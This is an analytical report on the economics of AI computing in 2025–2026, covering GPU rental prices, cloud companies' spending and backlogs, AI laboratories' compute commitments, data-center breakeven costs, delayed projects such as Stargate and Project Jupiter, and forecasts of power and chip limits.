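Contract rents for H100s fell by about 43% between late 2023 and October 2025, as one would expect for an aging chip, then rose almost 40% in five months. The composite index barely moved, partly because companies that rent out chips on demand seldom change their posted prices. When demand rises, they run out of chips instead, and on-demand H100s had sold out by February 2026.

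SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from April 2026, reports that when the firm's analysts looked for just 64 H100s or similar chips, half the companies they asked had none. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. SemiAnalysis helps AI companies find chips to rent, so it has a commercial interest in this market, but its contract prices come from a survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers.

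Computing rents rose because of limited supply as well as demand. Memory prices jumped in January, server makers raised their own prices by even more, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters that would have added capacity.

GPU rents rose again in the autumn. The hourly rent for an H100 went from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to early September, according to data from the trading platform Ornn (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). The AI cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand GPU prices by 17–21% on October 1 (钛媒体, *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*). The level of rents is less certain than the direction. In mid-October, one index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, 2026, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*).

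Rationing by AI laboratories is weaker evidence of demand. In March 2025 OpenAI temporarily limited image generation because it was short of GPUs, and that summer Anthropic put weekly limits on its coding tool. But subscribers who pay a flat fee have little reason to limit their use, so some will hit a cap even when computing is fairly plentiful. Customers who pay for each use are a better guide to demand. They provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, when its total revenue was 14 times what it had been a year earlier.

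### The fall in November 2026

The market for rented AI chips weakened in late November, and rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell 30–40% within weeks, according to a report by The Information summarized in 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). SpaceX, which now rents out computing at the Memphis data centers xAI built, cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to $10–12. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply."

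Other prices moved less, and some rose. The chief executive of Featherless AI, which rents Blackwell chips, said its new three- to five-year contracts cost 20% less than the October average. Ornn's on-demand price for the B200, a Blackwell chip, fell 8.8% between November 8 and 24. But another measure of the B200's price rose 4.7% in the week to November 28, to $9.52, and the H100's price also rose, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Elon Musk, who has an interest as the seller, said that prices for SpaceX's large training clusters were still rising.

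财联社 gives several causes. A new US export order left more chips on the American market, at least for a while. According to Parekh's *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026), the restrictions now extend to Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Expensive credit and slow data-center construction also reduced AI companies' demand for chips. Slow construction can explain unsold servers, because a company with no powered hall has nowhere to put them, but it doesn't easily explain lower rents on chips that are already running. Those chips should become more valuable when new halls are late. The lower rents suggest that some customers need less computing than they expected, or that more computing has come onto the market.

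Some AI companies rented more computing capacity than they needed. Brokers say startups are quietly trying to rent out their spare capacity, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. Faisal (2026) adds in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* that one of these startups brings in tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business. Much of the spare capacity sits idle between training runs, so the surplus is partly a scheduling problem, but in the spring companies were keeping every chip they had.

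A few weeks of mixed prices can't show that the boom is over. SpaceX's reduced price was still above the $8.50 that Nebius began charging for a B200 in October. But customers were no longer taking everything on offer at the asking price, as they had been in April.

### Microsoft's September 2026 quarter

The largest cloud companies were still short of capacity in the autumn. In the quarter that ended in September, revenue from Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, grew 48%, and Microsoft's commercial *contracted backlog*, the revenue customers have committed to pay for services not yet delivered, rose 73% to $677 billion, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*. Microsoft had forecast more than $50 billion in capital spending but spent only $45.2 billion, according to Bishop (2026) in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*. Since the company had more customers than it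 could serve, weak demand is unlikely to explain the shortfall.

Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts that the figure reflected some delays in capacity the company had expected from third parties (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). She said that demand still exceeded supply and forecast spending of more than $50 billion in the next quarter.

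Her account is plausible because Microsoft's capital spending includes finance leases, which it records when they begin. If a landlord hands over a large building in October instead of September, the whole value of the lease moves into the next quarter, even though Microsoft's demand for the building hasn't changed. Late deliveries and timing are therefore largely the same explanation.

Caution about AI revenue does not fit well with Microsoft's other figures. Its backlog grew by about $286 billion in a year, and it planned to spend more in the next quarter. But Hood did not say how much of the roughly $5 billion spending shortfall came from delays, and an executive would rather attribute it to a landlord's delays than to doubts about revenue. If the late buildings arrive in the December quarter, spending should pass $50 billion. If spending falls short again and no sites are late, caution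 would become a more likely explanation.

Microsoft was therefore probably constrained that quarter by a shortage of powered sites rather than by present demand. Hood did not explain in that remark why the sites were late. The landlords could have been waiting for power, transformers, electricians or a loan.

### What a backlog is worth

Microsoft's $677 billion backlog includes ordinary software contracts as well as AI computing. Customers have promised this money, but Microsoft can't collect it until it delivers the service, so a growing backlog partly reflects data centers that have not opened.

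Much of the AI backlog comes from a few customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, or $276.2 billion in all. Anthropic owes the money only as the cloud companies deliver the capacity, but it must pay even if it doesn't use it. These contracts are firm as long as Anthropic can pay. If it couldn't, all three companies would lose a large customer at once, and none could easily rent the capacity to the other two.

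Other commitments guarantee much less revenue than their headline totals. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or almost $45 billion in all. But either company can leave with 90 days' notice, according to a passage from SpaceX's share-sale filing quoted by Willison (2026), so only about $3.75 billion is guaranteed at any time. Parekh reports that Anthropic had handed back some of the rented chips by the end of November, just before SpaceX's price cut became public.

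### Whether the AI laboratories can pay

Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. It earned more than two dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing, up from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025.

Anthropic's commitments are far larger. Tully counts $630 billion of infrastructure contracts, of which Anthropic can't cancel 70%, or $441 billion. If that were spread evenly over six and a half years, about the length of the Microsoft commitment, Anthropic would owe $68 billion a year. Its second-quarter revenue was equivalent to $46 billion a year. Revenue more than doubled between the first quarter and the second, so Anthropic could cover the payments even if growth became much slower.

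The risk is that Anthropic's customers have promised very little in return. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, or 2.4% of the $441 billion Anthropic can't avoid paying. Anthropic is trying to move large customers to multi-year contracts with minimum payments. It also had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, and in October observers expected its planned share sale to raise another $100 billion. Together these would cover half of the $441 billion without any revenue.

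In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing future models, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving current customers. The total is higher than Tully's figures imply, so the definitions probably differ. Laboratories often use investors' money to develop models they expect to sell later. If investors lost confidence, this part of current demand for computing would shrink even if every paying customer stayed.

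OpenAI depends more on investors. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and nearly half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on leaked accounts. In the first quarter of 2026 it had revenue of about $5.7 billion and an operating loss of $7 billion, or 122% of revenue, according to press figures quoted by the newsletter Augment Pulse. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, nearly eight times its annual revenue at the first-quarter rate. His estimate is a year old and some of those deals may have changed, but OpenAI clearly needs either very fast growth or years of outside funding.

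### How long chips keep earning

In 2025, the investor Michael Burry accused big technology companies of inflating their profits by assuming that chips last too long. A company that spreads a $36,000 share of a server's cost over six years reports $6,000 of depreciation a year, compared with $12,000 a year over three years. The company has spent the same cash in both cases, but the longer schedule makes the investment look better.

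So far, H100 rental prices support the companies. Four years after its launch, the chip rents for more than it did in 2025, and SemiAnalysis found customers renewing contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. Older chips have done worse, though they still earn something. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median posted price for the oldest age group fell 40% between October 2024 and November 2026, from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour.

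How long an old chip keeps earning money depends heavily on how scarce new ones are. A company that can't get a Rubin will pay well for an H100. If Rubins became plentiful, the company would prefer them because they do more work with the same electricity, and the H100's rent could fall below the cost of running it. The high rents of 2026, set during a shortage, are therefore poor evidence of how long chips will keep earning once it ends.

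### Breaking even on one gigawatt

How much rent would a new data center need? Suppose a company builds a gigawatt of facility power at Bernstein's price of $47.3 billion, and:

- the servers cost $32.3 billion and last six years
- the land, building and electrical and cooling equipment cost $15 billion and last 20 years
- lenders and shareholders require 10% a year
- electricity costs $1.3 billion a year, and staff and maintenance cost $1 billion
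- customers rent the 256,000 accelerators for 85% of all hours.

Equal yearly payments, as on a mortgage, would repay the servers at $7.4 billion a year and the site at $1.8 billion.

yearly cost = $7.4 billion + $1.8 billion + $1.3 billion + $1.0 billion = $11.5 billion

hours rented = 256,000 × 8,760 × 85% = 1.91 billion

break-even rent = $11.5 billion ÷ 1.91 billion = $6.02 per accelerator-hour

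This yearly cost is lower than the earlier figures for a data center bought entirely with debt, because the owner pays less interest as it repays the loan and because the building outlasts the servers. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Yearly cost, billion dollars | Break-even rent, dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 6.02 |
| Capital costs 16% | 13.6 | 7.13 |
| Servers last four years | 14.3 | 7.48 |
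| Customers rent 60% of hours | 11.5 | 8.53 |

The project looks sound at late-2026 rents, but its owner needs an average of $6.02 over six years. A B200 rented for $6.75 in September, by Ornn's measure, and a Vera Rubin accelerator should command more because it is faster. If rents fell 20% a year, the owner would have to start at $9.23 to reach that average and would be charging about $3 by the sixth year. H100 contract rents fell faster than that, by about 25% a year, from late 2023 until the shortage of 2026 reversed the trend.

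The example also shows why the November reports matter to anyone deciding whether to build. A five-year contract at $8 an hour would leave a good profit. After a 35% cut, the same contract would bring in $5.20 an hour, and the company would lose money. Its lender would probably refuse the loan, even though the company might still rent out every accelerator.

If all of the roughly 15 GW added worldwide in a year cost this much, its owners would need around $170 billion in additional revenue every year, or an equivalent gain from using the computing themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI together were taking in about $69 billion a year, based on their latest reported quarters. This comparison overstates the gap because Google and Meta use much of their capacity for their own products and many data centers have cheaper chips. Even so, a great deal of the money would have to come from other customers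 or from the laboratories' future growth.

### The dropped leases of 2025

In early 2025, sceptics took Microsoft's data-center cancellations as proof of weak demand. In February, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts of US data centers. In March they added that it had dropped about 2 GW of projects in the United States and Europe. They concluded that Microsoft had more capacity than its own forecast required, and linked part of the change to a decision not to host more of OpenAI's training. Microsoft replied that it might adjust its pace in some areas but was still growing strongly.

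TD Cowen also reported that Google and Meta had taken over some of the capacity Microsoft dropped. The sceptics were right about prices until October 2025, when H100 rents stopped falling. The spring shortage followed, and by September 2026 Microsoft was turning customers away while it waited for other companies to finish overdue buildings. At least in hindsight, its forecast had been too low, or it had given up sites it would soon want.

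That mistake doesn't refute the broader sceptical argument. In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, Wang and Chen (2026) call AI "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics." They find solid support for the large chip and cloud companies, which already have revenue and high margins. They are more worried about highly valued private laboratories, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-center projects. Those are also the companies for which expected revenue is most likely to be the binding constraint, because they have no other business to cover the losses from a bad forecast. Microsoft could absorb the losses from misjudging demand for 2 GW, but neither a newcomer with one site nor its lender could absorb the losses if that site failed to earn the expected revenue.

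### Whether shortages prevent a glut

Optimists reply that the industry can't overbuild while it is short of memory, turbines and grid connections. SemiAnalysis argued in April 2026 that scarcity would keep all computing in demand, however old the chip. This argument is reasonable over a year or two. If physical limits hold new capacity to 15 GW and customers would pay for 20 GW, every new hall will fill. Some suppliers, such as TSMC, also discount their customers' forecasts before they build.

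However, a shortage mostly delays the excess. Tunguz (2026), in *The AI Bullwhip*, describes how a small rise in demand grows as it passes up a slow supply chain. Double ordering adds to the effect, and new factories open years later, when the need may have passed. He expects new production lines for transformers, flash memory and turbines to start delivering in 2027 and 2028. After the pandemic, memory makers had a glut that cost them more than $20 billion and led some to cut production by as much as 40%. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, doesn't predict a date for a similar glut in AI, but one could occur even while demand is rising, if it rises more slowly than the factories were built for.

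Shortages also make today's data centers expensive, so companies that build after the shortages end could undercut their owners. If the price of memory and storage halved, the gigawatt in the example would cost $41.7 billion, and its break-even rent would drop from $6.02 to $5.34. A company that built later could then make money charging $5.50, but a company that had paid full price would lose money at that rent.

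A shortage of one input doesn't prevent a surplus of another. In November 2026, some sellers had servers they couldn't sell while Microsoft was waiting for buildings. Because grid connections are scarce, the owner of a powered hall can expect a tenant even in a weak market, but that scarcity doesn't protect a company that has borrowed to buy chips and has no hall to put them in.

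## What delayed projects show

Microsoft and other companies were waiting for overdue buildings in the autumn of 2026. Several research firms count late data centers, and news articles often cite these counts as proof that power, electrical parts or local opposition is holding the industry back. The most quoted count has changed a lot as people have repeated it.

### How a forecast of delays became "half canceled"

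In *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026), published on February 24, the energy data firm Sightline Climate examined 777 data centers of more than 50 megawatts announced worldwide since 2024. It reported that about 140 of them, with at least 16 GW of capacity, were due to open in 2026. Only about 5 GW was under construction, and the other 11 GW showed no visible progress. Sightline predicted that 30–50% of the 16 GW, or roughly 5 to 8 GW, would not open by the end of the year.

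The forecast therefore covered the whole world, and it concerned delays. Sightline knew of only nine canceled projects, according to Latitude Media (2026).

News coverage soon dropped both points. On the day of the release, Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, added that the late data centers "may never be built at all." On April 1, Bloomberg ran a story about imported electrical parts. According to Digital Watch's *Power hardware shortages are delaying AI data centre expansion, despite record investment* (2026), the story used Sightline's figures for the United States alone, about 12 GW due in 2026 with around a third under construction, and said that close to half of the year's planned US projects would be late or canceled. TechSpot (2026) then misreported the worldwide 16 GW as a US figure and the 11 GW without visible construction as "another 16 GW."

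In June, Zou and Taylor announced in *The IPO boom is back, baby!* that they were renaming Sightline, the company they had founded, as Currence. In July, Patrizio's *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (2026) repeated the February figures and attributed them to Currence. SoftwareSeni's *Why US AI Data Centre Delays and Cancellations Persist Despite Record Investment* cites Sightline and Currence side by side, as if two firms had reached the same result. By October 20, the headline of KRDO's *Tech companies need more data centers* (2026) referred to "nearly half of all planned projects," which would include projects due years later.

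### Whether the original count was right

Sightline's numbers are hard to reconcile. If only 5 GW was under construction in February, the company's forecast required another 3 to 6 GW to open by December at sites where nobody had visibly started building. That is nearly impossible with build times of 12 to 18 months, so either the forecast was too optimistic or the construction figure was too low.

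Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that the construction figure was far too low. By their satellite analysis, the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 GW in the United States. They also argue that many of the other projects never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. For example, when APR Energy announced a 400 MW Texas campus in June 2025, with the first phase to begin in early 2026, it was still looking for a developer and a customer. Some public estimates count all 1.2 GW of the Cloudburst campus in San Marcos, Texas, as due in 2026, although its developer had promised only 50 MW that year. That error alone would account for about a tenth of a 12 GW total.

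Knuhtsen and colleagues write for SemiAnalysis, which sells a competing database. The company's forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 had changed in six months by about 1% for data centers that hyperscalers build themselves, and by less than 5% for those that other companies build and rent out. SemiAnalysis had already moved doubtful projects to 2028 or later, so the steady forecast doesn't prove that projects are on time. It does suggest that careful forecasters never expected much of the capacity that Sightline counts as missing.

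Later counts also found delays, though fewer than the phrase "half canceled" implies. SynMax, which tracks construction by satellite, estimated in April that about 40% of US AI data centers due in 2026 were at risk of running more than three months late. The companies denied it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. In June, SynMax found that several projects were ahead of public expectations but that about 4.5 GW had slipped to late 2027.

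In October, Bryant cited Currence's finding that half of the large projects announced for 2026 had not started construction. At normal build times, none of those projects could open that year. The finding is good evidence that announced dates are unreliable, but it does not independently confirm the February forecast, because Currence produced both.

### What the counts show about causes

Writers have used nearly the same figures to support different explanations. Wang emphasized a power bottleneck, and Bloomberg emphasized electrical parts. Denning (2026), in *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance*, blamed both power and public resistance. Zou and Taylor say that "power, not capital, is the bottleneck," but their company sells data on how data centers get their power.

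The research firm Data Center Watch tracks local opposition, and Denning cites its finding that about 75 projects worth $130 billion were blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. Because the list includes only projects that met opposition, it can't show whether opposition matters more than power or money. *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어* (정, 2026) cites a broader *Financial Times* count of at least 47 large US projects that had run late, been withdrawn or failed to win approval by mid-October. That count includes more causes but fewer projects, probably because it covers only the biggest ones.

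Developers' explanations can be incomplete too. One developer blamed zoning changes when it dropped a 250-megawatt project, although residents had also protested about its water use, air pollution and costs (Fortune, 2026). Core Scientific missed its target of delivering 250 megawatts to CoreWeave by the end of 2025, most visibly at its campus in Denton, Texas. The company cited permits, a redesign for new Nvidia hardware, weather and construction problems. Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that an exploding transformer also contributed.

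A site where construction has not started may lack power, money, a tenant or a serious developer. APR Energy's campus lacked at least a tenant and a development partner, so a grid connection alone would not have produced any compute. Developers had not disclosed how they would get power for a quarter of the projects Sightline expected in 2026. They may have had no power source, or they may have kept their plans private.

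Inexperience probably explains some of the delays. First-time developers account for almost half of the US pipeline by capacity, according to BloombergNEF figures that Bryant cites, and Sightline found the worst delays among smaller and newer companies. A newcomer may order equipment too late, underestimate how long permits take and struggle to borrow, all on the same project. Its delay is therefore weak evidence of which input is scarce for everyone else.

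Individual projects are more informative because permits and satellite images show which inputs were still missing. A project's limiting input is the one whose earlier arrival alone would have brought compute online sooner.

### Colossus

xAI built its first Colossus data center, a 140-megawatt site in Memphis, in 122 days in 2024, but the grid could at first supply only about 6% of the power it needed. Without its gas turbines, xAI would have had to leave most of the servers off until the utility upgraded the connection.

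xAI also saved time by using a former Electrolux appliance factory instead of putting up a new building. It did the whole job in less time than the 150 days Epoch AI allows just for fitting out a finished building. xAI had good reason to advertise this speed, and a build time leaves out the search for a site. Even so, an ordinary project that had to clear land, build a hall and wait for the grid could not have come close.

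### Stargate's seven sites

Stargate offers a better comparison because its sites share one customer, OpenAI, but have different developers and power supplies. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) surveyed all seven US sites in April, using satellite images and public documents.

| Site | Planned GW | Construction began | Power | Progress by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Spring 2024 | On-site gas and grid | Four of eight buildings operating |
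| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Summer 2025 | On-site gas | Roofing the first building |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Summer 2025 | On-site, type unknown | Framing and roofing the first building |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico (Project Jupiter) | 2.2 | Late 2025 | On-site gas | Foundations |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Late 2025 | Grid | Foundations |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | Late 2025 | Probably grid | Some land cleared |
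| Port Washington, Wisconsin (Lighthouse) | 1.3 | Early 2026 | Grid | Foundations |

The sites that started earliest were furthest along, whatever their power source. Most of Stargate's missing capacity in April was at sites where construction had started recently, so it shouldn't be counted as delayed. Epoch projected that five of the sites would finish in the last quarter of 2028, which suggests a rough estimate rather than a detailed schedule for each.

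### Abilene

The survey put Abilene's operating capacity at 0.6 GW, including cooling. Epoch's *AI energy use* gives only 0.3 GW for all of Stargate in the same month, but the higher figure fits the satellite evidence better. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimated 0.421 GW of IT power on March 7, or about 0.59 GW with Epoch's usual allowance for cooling and other overhead. SynMax had separately confirmed with heat-sensing drones that the first two buildings were running (*Vulcan Weekly Research*).

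In March, the other four buildings had roofs, but crews were still fitting them out. The substation looked complete. Extra accelerators or grid power would have gone unused because the halls were not ready for servers. Faster installation of cooling, cables and racks was the change most likely to have brought compute online sooner, and that mainly requires skilled workers and equipment.

Satellite images can't show whether a substation is carrying power, and the Stargate partners don't publish their timelines, so outside observers have to infer the cause of any delay. Abilene also wasn't clearly late. Epoch expected its last building to open in the third quarter of 2026, a little over two years after construction began, which would be slightly faster than BloombergNEF's average construction time.

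### The expansion that lost its tenant

Abilene is also a case where money and demand were the problem. From mid-2025, OpenAI and Oracle discussed expanding the campus from 1.2 GW to about 2 GW. They gave up in early 2026 because of financing disputes and OpenAI's frequently changing forecasts of its computing needs, according to Powerstack, a newsletter from Sightline. OpenAI and Oracle said their agreement for 4.5 GW at other sites was unchanged, and Epoch reports that OpenAI decided to direct the capacity elsewhere. The companies had reason to play down a dispute, but in both accounts Crusoe, the developer, lost its tenant for the expansion.

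Crusoe needed a committed customer more than chips or another permit, and it found one quickly. Meta showed interest at once, and by mid-April Microsoft had taken on the adjacent 900-megawatt site. Losing the tenant may have delayed the project by some months, but it probably reduced the industry's capacity very little. A tally of failed deals would count this as a cancellation, even though Microsoft's arrival suggests strong demand for well-placed sites.

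Nscale could lose Anthropic as a tenant if it fails to secure funding for its planned West Virginia data center, 정 reports. A company with a less attractive site could have more trouble securing funding. A loan would bring Nscale's compute online sooner only if the power, equipment and permits are ready.

### Lighthouse

Vantage is building the 1.3 GW Lighthouse campus in Port Washington, north of Milwaukee, and Oracle will own the computing hardware. The campus will draw power from the grid, so it depends on regulators approving the necessary transmission lines and on the utility finishing them in time.

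By mid-2026, that approval had not reduced Lighthouse's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* reports that around July, two buildings were about half roofed and the foundation of a third was half done. The site could not have used grid power that month even if a full gigawatt had arrived. If a building takes 150 days to open after its roof is finished, the first was unlikely to open before early 2027.

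Transmission could still become the binding constraint. If the halls are ready in 2027 and the lines are not, each month saved on the lines will bring compute online a month sooner. Faster approval will not bring the opening date forward if the lines are ready first, but it still removes a risk, so Vantage and Oracle have an interest in pressing regulators to move quickly in either case.

### Project Jupiter

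Project Jupiter, in southern New Mexico, is the clearest case of a missing permit. STACK Infrastructure is developing the campus for Oracle, with two on-site gas plants meant to avoid a wait for the grid. Knuhtsen and colleagues reconstructed most of what followed from regulators' files:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | A contract with the pipeline company Transwestern sets August 15, 2026 as the date for gas to arrive |
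| January 29, 2026 | Transwestern asks the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) for expedited approval |
| March 20 | New Mexico's land office refuses to let the pipeline cross state land |
| March 23 | State environmental officials postpone their decision on the gas plants from April to July |
| April 27 | Oracle withdraws the turbine applications and applies to use fuel cells |
| May 15 | FERC begins a full review and asks for routes that avoid state land |
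| September | Oracle warns its partners that power may be late |

Air pollution was the first obstacle. The developer had applied for two separate plants, each with a cap just under the 250-ton threshold for a major review. State officials calculated that one plant could emit up to 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year and the other up to 388. Fuel cells should cut the total to about 37 tons, which largely solves the problem. But they also need gas, and the campus still had no pipeline.

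The planned pipeline would carry 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day, equivalent to 4.9 GW of heat. If the fuel cells convert half of that to electricity, they would produce about 2.4 GW, enough for the whole 2.2 GW campus. Transwestern told regulators it had no workable alternative route, so SemiAnalysis moved its estimate for first power from 2027 to 2029.

If that estimate is right, permission for the pipeline would bring compute online sooner than any other input. Extra accelerators would go into storage, and extra fuel cells would have no fuel. The missing pipeline was probably not yet reducing available compute in 2026, since crews were still working on foundations in February. It will start to do so when the first hall is otherwise ready.

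Oracle has told different audiences different things. In June it told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, and it has publicly kept to that schedule. Its September warning was a *force majeure* notice, which invokes a contract clause excusing a company from delays it could not control. Such a notice could protect Oracle from some of the costs of a late opening, as Bryant explains, so Oracle had a financial reason to blame outside events. It also had a reason to reassure shareholders. The regulators' files are better evidence than either statement, and they support the warning more than the schedule.

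### What fast projects had in common

xAI and Crusoe both used on-site gas to avoid waiting for the grid, but so does Project Jupiter. The difference is that xAI and Crusoe could get fuel to their generators. Jupiter's pipeline contract allowed less than seven months between the application to FERC and the first gas.

Data centers can open quickly without generating their own power. More than half of those due in 2026 planned to connect to the grid, and only 3% planned to rely entirely on their own power, according to Latitude Media. Nearly 6 GW of capacity opened worldwide in 2025, a record. According to Sightline's report, quoted by Axios, developers that "locked in power and equipment contracts early" were bringing capacity online quickly.

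Fast projects also saved time on the building. xAI reused a factory. DataOne, which is building a 300-megawatt campus in New Jersey for the AI cloud company Nebius, used precast walls and factory-built parts. DataOne hoped to finish its first 50 megawatts in four months, but late deliveries added two months, and installing the electrical and cooling equipment took much longer than putting up the shell. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the hall took 10 or 11 months, which is still very fast for a company that had never built a US data center.

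Even that estimate may be too generous. Knuhtsen and colleagues inferred from cooling units on the roof that the first 25 megawatts were ready around October 2025. SynMax later flew a heat-sensing drone over a 50-megawatt hall in Vineland, New Jersey, which appears to be the same building. All the cooling units were in place and the reported start date had passed, but the hall had no power.

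## Estimates that compare chips, power and money

Epoch AI, CSIS and Morgan Stanley have all tried to estimate how much data-center capacity each input could support, and all three treat power as the most serious limit in the United States. Forecasters need such estimates to project the national shortfall in 2028, because a drone flight over one hall can show only what that hall lacks.

### Epoch AI's 2024 report

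In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a single training run could be by 2030. It measured size by the number of arithmetic operations, which was about 2 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-4. The table converts Epoch's results into multiples of GPT-4's total.

| Limit | Expected by 2030 | Largest training run, as a multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 500–15,000 |
| Power across linked data centers | 2–45 GW | 1,000–100,000 |
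| Chips | Equivalent of 20–400 million H100s | 5,000–250,000 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of text or other media) | 3,000–10 million |
| Latency, the unavoidable delays within a run | No physical quantity | 150,000–5 million |

Epoch concluded that a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's was probably feasible. It expected power to bind first, followed by chips.

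To estimate the power such a run would need, Epoch started from Meta's Llama 3.1, which used 16,000 H100s and about 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic to halve the remaining power needed, and runs to last three times as long. With these changes, the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or 6 GW.

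Epoch expected total US data-center capacity to grow 15% a year, from 40 GW to about 90 GW in 2030. Ordinary computing would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might use about a quarter of that AI capacity, or 8 GW, for one training run.

AI's share has grown much faster than this. By Epoch's later count, AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 needed about 30 GW. If 60% of them were in the United States, a share Morgan Stanley has used, the chips there needed about 18 GW. At the growth rate of 2026, that figure would pass 30 GW in 2027, three years earlier than in Epoch's power forecast. Some of those chips may be in storage, but the forecast still looks too low. Epoch based it partly on utilities' growth plans and called it conservative.

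The chip forecast has held up better. An H100 needs about 1,750 watts, including servers and cooling, so 30 GW is enough for 17 million of them. Epoch's central estimate was that one training run could use the equivalent of 100 million H100s in 2030. Epoch thought one company could gather at most 40% of the world's stock. At that share, the stock would have to reach 250 million, which means growing about 70% a year from the end of 2025. AI power capacity grew by roughly half in 2026, and newer chips do more work per watt, so supply seems to be growing at close to that rate.

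### The CSIS scenarios

CSIS's *The AI Power Surge*, which dates from around early 2025, starts with money. It uses the same three historical comparisons as CSIS's labor estimate, with an investment surge that lasts two years (the dot-com boom), five (the personal computer) or at least eight (electrification). CSIS divides each year's spending by the falling price of computing to find how many chips companies would buy, then multiplies by the power each chip needs. In the longest scenario, the calculation for 2030 is:

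159 million H100-equivalents × 249 watts = about 40 GW of new demand that year

After subtracting worn-out chips, AI would need 84 GW in 2030, up from 4 GW in 2024. Total spending would reach $2.35 trillion.

CSIS judged power the most serious challenge. The 84 GW was about equal to the record demand on the Texas grid, and US peak demand had barely changed in over a decade. The chips would take 15–50% of TSMC's capacity, which CSIS considered large but feasible. It also thought the US could afford the AI equipment, on which interest and depreciation would come to $430 billion in 2030, compared with about $7.3 trillion for the rest of US business.

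That ranking is less rigorous than it looks, because CSIS judged each input by a different standard. It compared the financing with the whole economy, a comparison that can't show whether a company like CoreWeave could borrow at a reasonable rate. It compared the chips with TSMC's wafers, leaving out high-bandwidth memory and packaging, which were scarcer. It never calculated how much power the country could add by 2030.

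CSIS also underestimated the cost. Its figures imply at most $28 billion per gigawatt, while Bernstein's 2026 price is $47.3 billion, which would bring the cost of 84 GW to about $4 trillion. But spending has risen faster than CSIS expected. The four largest cloud companies alone would spend $2.35 trillion in a little over three years at their 2026 rate of about $725 billion a year.

### Morgan Stanley's arithmetic

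Morgan Stanley starts with chips. The clearest account of its method is by an anonymous newsletter writer, Waggs (2026), in *Can the grid deliver the watts the chips have already ordered?*, working from a spreadsheet the bank gave clients in June. The bank takes the number of AI chips it expects manufacturers to ship, converts them into servers, and multiplies by each server's maximum rated power. It adds 10% for storage, makes an allowance for cooling, and assigns part of the total to the United States. It then subtracts the power it expects to be available:

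gap = power the chips need − sites under construction − spare grid capacity − on-site and other sources

By October the bank expected US data centers to need 97 GW through 2028, according to Xinhua's *美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈* (2026). It expected a shortfall of 70 GW without on-site sources and 33 GW with them. 李 gives the contributions from turbines and engines, and from fuel cells. The other amounts in the table are calculated by subtraction.

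| Item | GW through 2028 |
|---|---|
| Power needed | 97 |
| Sites under construction and spare grid capacity | −27 |
| On-site gas turbines and engines | −19 |
| Bloom Energy's fuel cells | −6 |
| Nuclear power, converted bitcoin mines and any other sources | −12 |
| Gap | 33 |

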